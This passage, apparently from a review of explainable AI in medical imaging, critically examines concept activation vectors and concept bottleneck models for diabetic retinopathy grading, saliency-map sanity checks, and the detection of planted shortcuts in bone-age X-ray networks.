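For each of the six signs, they chose 45 photographs with the sign and 20 different sets of 45 photographs without it. They balanced the other signs between the positive and negative sets. For new vessels, they had to use nearly every outlined image available, all of them from FGADR. They then calculated TCAV scores on 50 test photographs of each grade.

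| Grade | Signs with the highest TCAV scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms |
| 2 | IRMA first, with soft exudates and microaneurysms also near the top |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates and IRMA |
| 4 | New vessels, followed by hard exudates and haemorrhages |

The sign rankings for grades 1, 3 and 4 fit the criteria well. At grade 2, the top sign was IRMA, which belongs mainly to grade 3, while haemorrhages and hard exudates, both typical of grade 2, ranked lower. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several grade-2 photographs did contain IRMA. They suggest that the network's reliance on IRMA at grade 2 partly explains why it graded several grade-3 eyes as 2.

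Their explanation is plausible. The scale requires *prominent* IRMA for grade 3, so an eye with only a little can correctly be graded 2. The explanation also fits the direction of the error, since a sign that raises the grade-2 output could make the network grade a grade-3 eye as 2. But they found the explanation after seeing the result. If IRMA had ranked last at grade 2, that would also have matched the criteria, so this ranking could hardly have counted against the network. To test the explanation, they could remove the grade-2 images with IRMA from the training set, retrain the network and see whether IRMA's score falls.

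The team also tried example images cropped to the area around the lesions, in case small signs were hard to detect in whole photographs. The ranking stayed the same, but the crops had to measure at least 520 by 520 pixels, so cropping removed almost nothing from low-resolution images. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the concept vectors captured the lesions or something else in the photographs.

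### When signs occur together

In FGADR, 1,424 of the 1,842 images have microaneurysms and 1,456 have haemorrhages, so at least 1,038 have both. In IDRiD, all 81 images with outlined lesions have microaneurysms and 80 have haemorrhages. Training on such images does little to make a network represent the two signs separately.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that a concept can get a high TCAV score just because it is correlated with one that affects the network's answer. They generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes, so they knew which features decided the class. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, whatever its colour. Stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores, but so did red, which had no bearing on the answer. When colour and shape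 were independent, only stripes and triangles scored high.

The two-activation example shows how this happens. Suppose haemorrhages have the vector (0.6, 0.8) and microaneurysms have (0.8, 0.6), which points in nearly the same direction. The products for microaneurysms are 0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.7. Both signs score 0.8, so we can't tell from the scores which of them the network uses. The HMA result at grade 1 may have a similar cause. If the HMA examples contained microaneurysms, the HMA vector would have pointed partly towards microaneurysms, and we would expect a high score.

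Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the concept vectors before interpreting any scores, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.96 for the two vectors above, which would be a clear warning. Kim and colleagues offer another remedy, the relative concept vector, which they used for their retinopathy signs. It separates images with one sign from images with other signs instead of from random images. Storås and Sundgaard balance the other signs, which serves the same purpose. These steps help when the overlap comes from the choice of examples, but they may not help much if the network itself learned to treat two signs as one.

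### Sensible scores from doubtful vectors

The most worrying result for medical use comes from a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained to recognise skin melanoma. The linear classifiers for each clinical sign used 70 images of the sign and 30 sets of negative images. With random negatives, the classifiers were 50% to 65% accurate on new images, where guessing would give 50%. With negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy was 60% to 75%. For simple features such as dark image corners, it was 80% to 90%.

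The second set of negatives caused another problem. Vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, should point away from each other, but they were often the most similar pairs, probably because the two signs shared the same negative images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful scores for the medical signs, even though irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. A ranking that matches medical knowledge therefore can't validate the vectors, because vectors that probably don't represent the signs can produce one too.

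Storås and Sundgaard don't report how accurately their linear classifiers recognised the signs in new photographs. Accuracy on the example images wouldn't show that the classifiers had learned the signs. The last block of a DenseNet-121 produces several hundred thousand activations per photograph, and if a linear classifier uses all of them, as Kim and colleagues describe, it can perfectly separate almost any two sets of 45 images, including two random ones.

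### Layers, locations and chance

The TCAV score also depends on the layer. In the artificial pictures, the linear classifiers could detect a cross with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, but crosses raised the output for a class according to one layer's TCAV score and lowered it according to the next layer's. Nicolson and colleagues rated the agreement between layers from 0, when they split evenly on the direction, to 1, when they all agree. Average agreement was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for a network trained on everyday photographs. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial pictures and 14% in the photograph network, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest.

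Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so contradictory scores between layers needn't be errors. An early layer might respond to the redness of a haemorrhage and a later one to its shape. But researchers who test only one layer, as Storås and Sundgaard did with the last block before the prediction, can't know whether another layer would have given the opposite answer. Testing several layers is an easy remedy. In the melanoma study, many of the medical signs scored consistently across layers, which was reassuring, although the vectors themselves were doubtful.

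A concept vector can also encode where a sign appears. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, they got a vector for stripes on the left. Similarly, if most example photographs of new vessels showed them on the optic disc, the vector might represent new vessels on the disc and perform poorly for vessels elsewhere.

The score also depends on chance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same test on the same network can give 0.7 with one set of random images and 0.5 with another. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of random images, N, grows, but the TCAV score often keeps varying. For some photographs the directional derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. More random images make these changes smaller,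 but the sign can still flip for a photograph whose derivative is exactly on the borderline.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting the random images into several sets and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Storås and Sundgaard used 20 negative sets, in line with this advice. But all 20 runs used the same 45 positive images, so they don't test whether another 45 photographs of haemorrhages would have given the same ranking.

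### Can a better score measure size?

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the instability to the hard cut at zero, where a product of 0.0001 counts as 1 and a product of −0.0001 counts as 0. They replace it with a smooth curve. In the version they recommend for calibrated results, each photograph contributes

Φ( S(x) / τ(x) )

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) that comes from uncertainty in the concept vector, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, the result is the probability that the sign truly raises the output for that photograph.

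In the worked example, suppose the errors in the entries of the haemorrhage vector are independent, each with a standard error of 0.2. Photograph 3, with a product of −0.2, then contributes 0.19 instead of 0, and photograph 4, with a product of 0.4, contributes 0.81 instead of 1. The other three still contribute almost exactly 1. These values describe what the researcher knows better than 0s and 1s do, and calculating them requires only one vector. Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise using all the example images to estimate a single vector, which contradicts Wenkmann and Garreau's advice for the ordinary score.

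The calibrated score still doesn't measure how much a sign matters, because it reflects the size of an effect only relative to the uncertainty about it. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, S(x) and τ(x) would shrink by the same factor, so their ratio and the score would stay the same. To learn how much haemorrhages move the grade, researchers would have to report the directional derivatives themselves or change the photographs and observe the output.

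*Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector* (2024) comes closer to this. The researchers pasted a single cotton wool spot, close to the blood vessels, into each of 50 photographs of healthy eyes. They measured how far the activations near the end of the network turned towards the average for diabetic eyes. The shift was small, which the researchers attribute to real diabetic eyes having many more lesions. That may be right, but a network that hardly used cotton wool spots would also show a small shift. Adding ten or twenty spots to each eye, and recording the predicted grade as well as the activations, would help distinguish the two explanations.

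### Models that grade from the signs alone

A concept bottleneck model lets a doctor who disagrees with the network correct it, which TCAV does not. A network first predicts which signs are present, and a second model, often a very simple one, calculates the grade from those predictions alone. If the network misses the new vessels in a photograph, a doctor can enter them by hand, and the second model recalculates the grade.

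Storås and Sundgaard built such a model from their grading network. They retrained the network to detect the six signs, then fitted a logistic regression that turns the six predictions into a grade. Every training image needed a grade and labels for all six signs, so they could use little training data besides FGADR. On photographs from all four datasets, the bottleneck model graded 24.8% correctly, against 81.2% for the ordinary network.

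They also measured the effect of correcting the network's sign predictions on the FGADR test images. They replaced its prediction with a very high value wherever it had missed a sign, and with a very low value wherever it had reported a sign that was absent.

| Model, on FGADR test images | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck model | 55.0% | 56.0% |
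| Bottleneck model, signs corrected in all images | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Bottleneck model, signs corrected only in misgraded images | 64.6% | 69.4% |

A clinic could not expect to reach 69.4%, because that figure comes from correcting the signs only in misgraded images. Picking out those images requires already knowing the right grade, and leaving the other images alone means no correct grade can become wrong. Correcting the signs in every image is the realistic case, and it raised balanced accuracy by three points but lowered plain accuracy by one.

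Correcting the predicted signs for the misgraded images raised accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, but correcting them for all the images did not raise it. So for every 100 photographs, the corrections must have fixed roughly 10 wrong grades and spoiled 11 right ones, which had depended on wrongly predicted signs. The very high and low replacement values may have disrupted the logistic regression, or the wrong predictions may have carried useful information about the grade.

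Even perfect detection of the six signs would leave some grades undecided, because those grades also depend on how many haemorrhages there are and where they are. A doctor who checks all six signs to correct the model has also done most of the grading.

### Information that leaks past the signs

The number a network predicts for a sign can encode more than whether the sign is present. Suppose a network gives a haemorrhage value of 0.7 to an eye with three haemorrhages and 0.99 to an eye with a hundred. The second step can then learn to assign grade 3 to any value above 0.95. A doctor would read 0.99 as near certainty that the eye has a haemorrhage, but the model is using it as a rough count. Researchers call this leakage. The extra information in this example is medically relevant, but information about which camera took the image could leak in the same way.

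*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A sign leaks information about the grade if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true presence or absence of the sign, Ĉ is the predicted value, Y is the grade, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is hard to notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that hid the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", because the team helped it to predict "male".

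Storås and Sundgaard's model was open to leakage. Its sign detector started from the weights of a grading network, so it already held information about the grade, and the logistic regression received the detector's score for each sign instead of a yes or no.

One remedy is to round each prediction to yes or no before the second step, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that yes-or-no signs reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. Rounding would also discard the rough count of haemorrhages that the grade sometimes needs. For retinopathy, it would be better to make the count an explicit concept that a doctor could check.

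Many designs accept the leak, or add a direct route from the image to the answer, because a strict bottleneck can make a model much less accurate. A direct route also makes leakage scores easy to misread. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. The difference was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model and 0.108 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

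### Retinopathy concept models since 2025

Recent retinopathy models differ mainly in how strictly they make the grade depend on the signs. *CBVLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, without further training. One of its prompts lists the signs, and the model picks which of the five grades matches them. A doctor can read everything in the list, but the list leaves out the number and spread of the lesions.

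Xu, Luo and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, treat the tendency of signs to occur together as useful information. Their model links the signs in a graph, with stronger links between signs that often appear together at a given grade. On two datasets, it was more accurate than a plain bottleneck model and than an ordinary network that predicts signs and grades side by side:

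| Model | Accuracy, DDR | Accuracy, MFIDDR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.3% | 73.7% |
| Plain bottleneck model | 80.8% | 73.0% |
| Graph model | 83.1% | 75.5% |

The plain bottleneck model lost less than one point here, which is good evidence that such models don't have to be inaccurate. Storås and Sundgaard's small training set probably explains much of their far larger loss. Leakage may also have helped the plain model, but the comparison doesn't measure it.

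The graph model's own signs are harder to interpret. The model first predicts a provisional grade directly from the image, then uses it to set the links between the signs. If the provisional grade is 3, the signs that usually accompany grade 3 influence one another more strongly. The model then computes the final grade from a long list of numbers for each sign, which leaves far more room for leakage than a single probability would. Some of the agreement between such a model's reported signs and its grade therefore comes from its design.

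The team also trained a version without human labels for the signs. To create labels, they gave two vision-language models each photograph and its grade, then combined the models' answers with the output of a lesion-outlining network. The grade therefore influenced the labels that were meant to explain it. This version detected signs less well than the one trained on human labels (area under the ROC curve of 0.897 versus 0.935).

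*PARAGraph* (2026) accounts for the number and spread of lesions by representing each one separately, with its type, size and position. It also uses the photograph's overall appearance in the prediction, in case lesions are badly outlined. This is sensible, but it also means the model can use shortcuts in the photograph to predict the grade.

The grading network of Uddin and colleagues has such a route, and the lesions may contribute little to its grades. The network multiplies the lesion information by a number that starts at zero, so it begins as an ordinary image classifier and uses the lesion outlines only if training increases that number. This fits the earlier finding that removing the outlines left its accuracy almost unchanged.

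*Look at What Matters* (2026) closes the direct route. Its model compares the photograph with 14 learned patterns, called lesion prototypes, and gives each a presence score x_k between 0 and 1. It then calculates

z = α Σ w_k x_k

P(grade > r) = σ(z − θ_r)

where w_k is the weight of pattern k, α is a scaling factor, θ_r is the threshold for exceeding grade r, and σ converts the result into a probability. A doctor can see exactly how much each pattern added to the grade, which no TCAV score provides. But the model learns its patterns from the grades, so a pattern could be anything that predicts severity, including a feature of the camera. The formula guarantees that the grade depends on the 14 patterns, and someone still has to establish that the patterns are lesions.

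*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this kind of claim: alter one region of a retinal photograph after another and record how the model's output changes for a concept such as lesions or blood vessels. The researchers compared a model that outlines structures with a vision-language model that identifies them. The outlining model located the concepts better, but the vision-language model's output for vessels depended more faithfully on the vessels themselves. Reliability also varied between concepts, so a good result for vessels doesn't justify trusting the same model's output for lesions.

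## From matching regions to sound reasoning: the argument and its premises

When a heat map falls on the bones a radiologist would examine, it is tempting to conclude that the network reasons soundly and will cope with new patients. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The map reflects what the network computes.
2. The highlighted region shows which feature the network uses.
3. The regions clinicians use are the right ones.
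4. The images the researchers examined are like those the network will meet in practice.

If any of these premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Researchers can test the first and the fourth, and the third is a fair assumption for bone age, within limits. The second is the weakest, because even a perfectly faithful heat map doesn't show which features of a region mattered.

Take an invented network that estimates bone age accurately on its test images. For a five-year-old girl, its heat map highlights the wrist, which is where an atlas would direct a radiologist at that age. Two very different networks could produce this map:

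- The *bone network* responds to how many carpal bones are visible and how large they are.
- The *brightness network* responds to how bright the wrist is. Many of the older children in its training data came from a hospital whose machine produced brighter X-rays, so brightness happened to predict age.

### Does the map reflect the network?

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how well it matches what clinicians expect, from its *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects the network's computation. People often confuse the two. The wrist map is plausible for both invented networks. It is also faithful for both, because both respond to the wrist. It would be worrying if a map highlighted the wrist whatever the network had learned, because nobody could tell it from a faithful map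 by looking.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test for this. They made a heat map with a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made the map again for the same image. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. The methods differed sharply:

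- Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random.
- Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed.
- Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird in one photograph stayed visible after the team had randomised many layers.

The second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new images. Their integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit clearly enough for an analyst to mistake them for sensible explanations.

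Part of the reason is that convolution by itself picks out edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, which sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for the pixel at position (i, j) is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) w_km

where l is the network's output, w_km are the nine filter weights, k and m each run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, a is the same at all nine positions, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the filter gives a positive result on one side and not on the other, so the gradient changes. This happens with random weights too. Integrated gradients adds a second effect. With a black baseline, it multiplies the gradients by the image itself, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image.

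The edges in a hand X-ray are mostly the outlines of bones and growth plates. A heat map that only traced edges would therefore highlight the anatomy that radiologists examine, especially the wrist, where several small bones lie close together. The map would seem to agree with radiologists but contain no information about the network.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to the result for their method in *A Note about*. They were responding to an earlier version of the work, which compared the sizes of the scores and ignored their signs. The images were handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for any network, and this alone pushes the correlation between two maps close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation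 fell to zero. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it was about 0.4, roughly what two sets of random scores give when both are multiplied by the same image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for integrated gradients on a larger network once its last layer was randomized.

This is a good defence of the scores but a weaker one of the pictures doctors see. Several medical displays drop the signs, as the *Deeplasia* maps did. Many bone-age teams also black out everything around the hand, which recreates the problem with the digits.

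Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection. If an image contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and faithful maps of the two would look alike. So they built images with content that a trained network should ignore. In one set, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. In their examples, plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one, so Guided Backprop can reflect training after all.

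A hand X-ray is the kind of image they had in mind, with one centred object on a dark background. Their argument shows that the mapping method isn't at fault, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to draw conclusions from the map. If a correct map would highlight the hand even for an untrained network, then a map that highlights the hand is no evidence of what a trained network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but reject it for ranking methods. A map of pure noise would get an excellent score, because it changes completely each time. A faithful map should keep some of its appearance, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a part of the image, the layers above them can't either. Many networks also have skip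 connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop, which does badly on the randomisation test, was better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the network's output when blurred. Ayhan and colleagues got a similar result on retinal photographs, where Guided Backprop ranked first of 14 methods. A method can do badly on the randomisation test and still find the regions a network uses. A small lesion on a smooth retina has sharp edges, so a map that traces edges will mark it, and a good network uses it too. The map then correctly shows what that network uses, but it might look much the same for a network that ignored lesions.

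*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists weight randomisation among the tests of faithfulness. But a method's result on one network may not hold for another. *Signal or noise?* randomised the weights of a network that detects an irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms. Most methods' maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals, except those from Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and a method the study calls Saliency, which is usually another name for the plain gradients that had passed in 2018. A team that publishes bone-age maps should therefore run the test on its own network. If the map still highlights the wrist when the weights are random, it gives no evidence about whether the team has the bone network or the brightness network.

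### Removing what the map highlights

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted parts of the image, as Ayhan and colleagues did with retinal photographs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applies this test to a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Most of the mapping methods located the lesion in malignant cases, so a doctor would have found their maps about equally convincing.

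The network was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes how much weight each should give to the others. The team could therefore remove a patch in two ways, by painting it over or by excluding it from the calculation altogether (attention masking). They removed patches in order of their map scores and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process. Lower values mean that confidence fell faster:

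| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With patches excluded, maps that marked the same lesion differed clearly in faithfulness. With black patches, no method did much better than random removal, probably because the altered images looked so unlike real scans that the network's confidence collapsed whichever patches were removed. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because the same two methods led with every kind of removal and the main change was how far they were from chance. The network was also right for only 57% of the test images, so the results might differ for a more accurate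 one.

Most of the bone-age networks described earlier are convolutional and have no attention layers to mask, so researchers have to paint over parts of the image and accept some of this distortion.

Few medical studies make this check. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a survey of radiology research from 2016 to 2021 found 179 studies that included explanations, and only one formally measured the quality of those explanations. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods and found that each failed at least one of their criteria. They recommend using a network trained to locate abnormalities instead. That is good advice for finding lesions, but a second network's outline doesn't explain what the first one relied on.

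### Does the region show which feature matters?

Suppose the wrist map passes every test of faithfulness. A doctor who sees it will probably assume that the network is responding to the carpal bones, but it could equally be responding to the exposure of the X-ray or the texture of the image. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, made an influential case against relying on explanations for individual patients, partly because users have to rely on their own intuition to decide which feature of a highlighted region mattered. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, gives the example of a fetal ultrasound with a highlight where the brain meets the skull. The network might be responding to the curve of the skull, the shape of structures in the brain, the texture of the tissue,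 or an artefact.

Some real networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays have made this kind of error by relying on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain usually lies on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a coarse heat map could easily look correct.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to Ghassemi and other critics but largely concede this point for images. They write that if a map highlights a kidney, we don't know whether the machine has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. They argue that the objection is weaker for health records, where an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning of its own.

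The best reply on behalf of heat maps is that they can still rule some faults out. Suppose a researcher starts with three possible explanations for the invented network's accuracy, the third being that it reads a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. With invented probabilities, seeing the wrist light up changes the researcher's beliefs as follows:

| What the network uses | Probability before | Chance of a wrist map | Probability after |
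|---|---|---|---|
| Carpal bones | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| Brightness of the wrist | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| Tag in the corner | 25% | 10% | 4% |

Agreement between the heat map and the clinician's region makes it more likely that the model relies on the carpal bones, but only by making it less likely that it relies on the tag. The carpal bones are still twice as likely as brightness, as they were before. Agreement is therefore evidence against faults outside the region, but not evidence for or against faults inside it. Even the evidence against outside faults depends on heat maps reliably showing when a model uses a tag, which the next section examines.

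To separate the bone network from the brightness network, researchers would have to change one feature and hold the other constant:

| Change to the X-ray | Bone network | Brightness network |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the wrist, leave the bones alone | Estimate stays about the same | Estimate rises |
| Erase one carpal bone, keep the average brightness | Estimate falls | Estimate stays about the same |

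Edited X-rays may look artificial, and the network could react to that. When a doctor has had to repeat an X-ray within a few days on another machine, comparing the network's estimates for the two images would avoid the problem, since the bones will hardly have changed.

A concept test might not help here. In the training data, brighter X-rays tend to show more carpal bones, so a concept vector for "many carpal bones" could point partly towards brightness. The vectors for microaneurysms and haemorrhages can overlap in the same way.

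Cinà and colleagues fall back on a more modest use for explanations, finding faults before a model reaches a clinical trial and while it is in use. Ghassemi seems to agree. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of Ghassemi's talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems. Both sides can accept a heat map as a way to catch some errors. They disagree about whether it should also reassure a doctor about a particular patient, and for images the critics have the stronger argument.

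### Are clinicians' regions the right standard?

Comparing a heat map with clinicians' regions assumes that clinicians know which regions matter and agree about them. The evidence on agreement is mixed. Specialists' bone-age estimates from the same hand X-ray differ by about six and a half months on average, and the boxes radiologists draw around abnormalities overlap only partly.

Clinicians' accounts of what they use may also be inaccurate. Eye tracking can't fully resolve this, because it records where people look, and they may not take in what is there. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, having added a picture of a gorilla to one of the scans. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report the gorilla, though most of those 20 had looked straight at it. An experienced reader may also take in the overall maturity of a hand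 at a glance, without fixing on any one bone. A heat map that matched eye movements perfectly could therefore still miss what the reader relied on.

Clinicians may also overlook useful information. Networks have learned to estimate the strength of glasses a patient needs and to identify the patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists cannot reliably do. The *Deeplasia* team's network could usually identify a child's sex from a hand X-ray. If images contain so much information that clinicians do not use, some of it may be relevant to bone age or retinopathy, and a network that used it would score lower on agreement with clinicians while making better predictions.

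The reply is that clinicians' signs are based on biology as well as habit. Growth plates close because the skeleton matures, and new vessels on the retina bleed. Doctors know roughly why these signs work, so they have some idea when they will fail, for example in a child whose growth disorder changes the shape of the bones. Nobody knows this about a feature that only a network can detect. That is a good reason to prefer the network that uses familiar signs when two are equally accurate, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar sign is wrong.

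Suppose a third version of the invented network responds to a fine texture in the wrist bones that no atlas mentions. The texture might be a real sign of maturity or a product of the X-ray machine. Radiologists' readings can't fully determine which, because the network learned from such readings. Researchers could instead follow the children and check whether the network's estimates predict when their growth plates close. The texture should help predict this at every hospital if it is a real sign of maturity, but not if it comes from one machine.

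### Do the images examined stand for those met in use?

Published maps are usually few and often selected. Lee and colleagues showed six, all from X-rays their network had classified correctly, and *Deeplasia* showed ten. Suppose a network uses a visible shortcut on one X-ray in ten. Ten maps chosen at random would miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Researchers would need 29 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it, or 299 if the network used the shortcut on one X-ray in a hundred. These figures assume random selection. Maps picked because they looked typical could miss the shortcut every time.

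The harder objection is that other hospitals have different machines and patients, and a larger sample from the same hospital doesn't resolve it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that a heat map that highlights the right region in one case may not do so in other cases or on other scanners. It also describes mammography networks that learned features of one manufacturer's images and did worse on images from other manufacturers' equipment.

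The brightness network's failure would be harder to notice. At a new hospital where every X-ray is bright, it would overestimate the bone age of most small children, but its heat map would still highlight the wrist. Cinà and colleagues suggest that doctors who see explanations for their own patients can help monitor a system, but these doctors would see nothing unusual. Comparing the network's estimates with radiologists' readings at the new hospital would expose the error quickly, without a heat map.

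### What disagreement can mean

Suppose the map had left the girl's wrist dark and highlighted the muscle beside her thumb, where Wang's gradients were strongest within the hand. The network may be using something it shouldn't, the method may have put the scores in the wrong place, or the muscle may contain information that the atlas leaves out. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that it is hard to distinguish a model's errors from those of the method that explains it. With medical images, the mismatch may also come from a gap in the clinical standard.

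Two experiments would help separate them. One would replace the muscle in an X-ray with another child's and check whether the estimate changes. The other would measure accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data.

| Where the fault lies | Estimate after replacing the muscle | Accuracy at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which uses the muscle as a shortcut | Changes | Falls |
| The method, which marked a region that hardly matters | Barely changes | No particular expectation |
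| The clinical standard, which omits a useful region | Changes | Holds up |

The third result would still need explaining, because a network that used the muscle to correct for exposure would give it too.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, describes a case where the fault seems to lie with the model. A network correctly classified two brain scans as showing a tumour. In one, it relied on an area that matched the tumour fairly well, but in the other it relied on the patient's eyeball. An eyeball doesn't cause a brain tumour, so a doctor can be fairly sure that the network was wrong to use it. Researchers now often remove the eyes and skull from brain scans before training. Like blacking out the background of a hand X-ray, this removes the shortcut but also the chance to see whether the network would have used it.

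In other cases the standard is more likely to be at fault. The networks that Ayhan and colleagues tested on macular scans probably used the shape of the fovea. The experts had not marked this feature, but it could well change with the disease.

Mapping methods can also produce conflicting maps of the same X-ray. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises doctors to consult validation data and raise the discrepancy with the supplier, rather than choose the map that fits their expectations, which would defeat the purpose of an audit. Researchers can be tempted to do the same, as Xu and colleagues were when they counted a highlighted camera artefact as the older method's error.

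## Faults that maps miss: planted hospital tags and altered X-rays

X-ray networks learn shortcuts, such as the chest drains and mammography equipment described earlier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Heat maps have sometimes exposed such faults. In a well-known case outside medicine, one showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

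Adebayo and colleagues point out that in many of these successes, the researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was. To find out what happens when nobody knows or suspects, Adebayo's team planted shortcuts in hand X-rays. The maps could show a visible shortcut in an X-ray that contained it, but otherwise they were not a reliable way to detect one. Altering the X-ray, or testing the network on children from elsewhere, can expose faults more directly, though it often doesn't reveal their cause.

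### Planting the shortcut

The team used the RSNA bone-age images and sorted them into five classes: infancy, pre-puberty, early and middle puberty, late puberty, and post-puberty. They then altered the training images so that one of three signals marked the pre-puberty class:

- a tag with the letters "MGH", like a hospital's label
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

None of these is related to how mature a hand is, but a network can use any of them to recognise the class. The team trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, and repeated the training five times from different random starting weights. They did the same with knee X-rays graded for arthritis and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

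A network trained on tagged images might still ignore the tag, so the team checked. They took images that had no tag and that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and ran the network again:

reliance score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it)

If 90 out of 100 such X-rays switch to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The team counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class. This check is an altered-image test, and it gives a clear result without a heat map as long as someone thinks to try a tag.

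### What the heat maps showed

The team made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, and integrated gradients with a black baseline. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, to compare the maps with one another and with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. As a rule of thumb, they treated an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

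| Maps compared (bone age) | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
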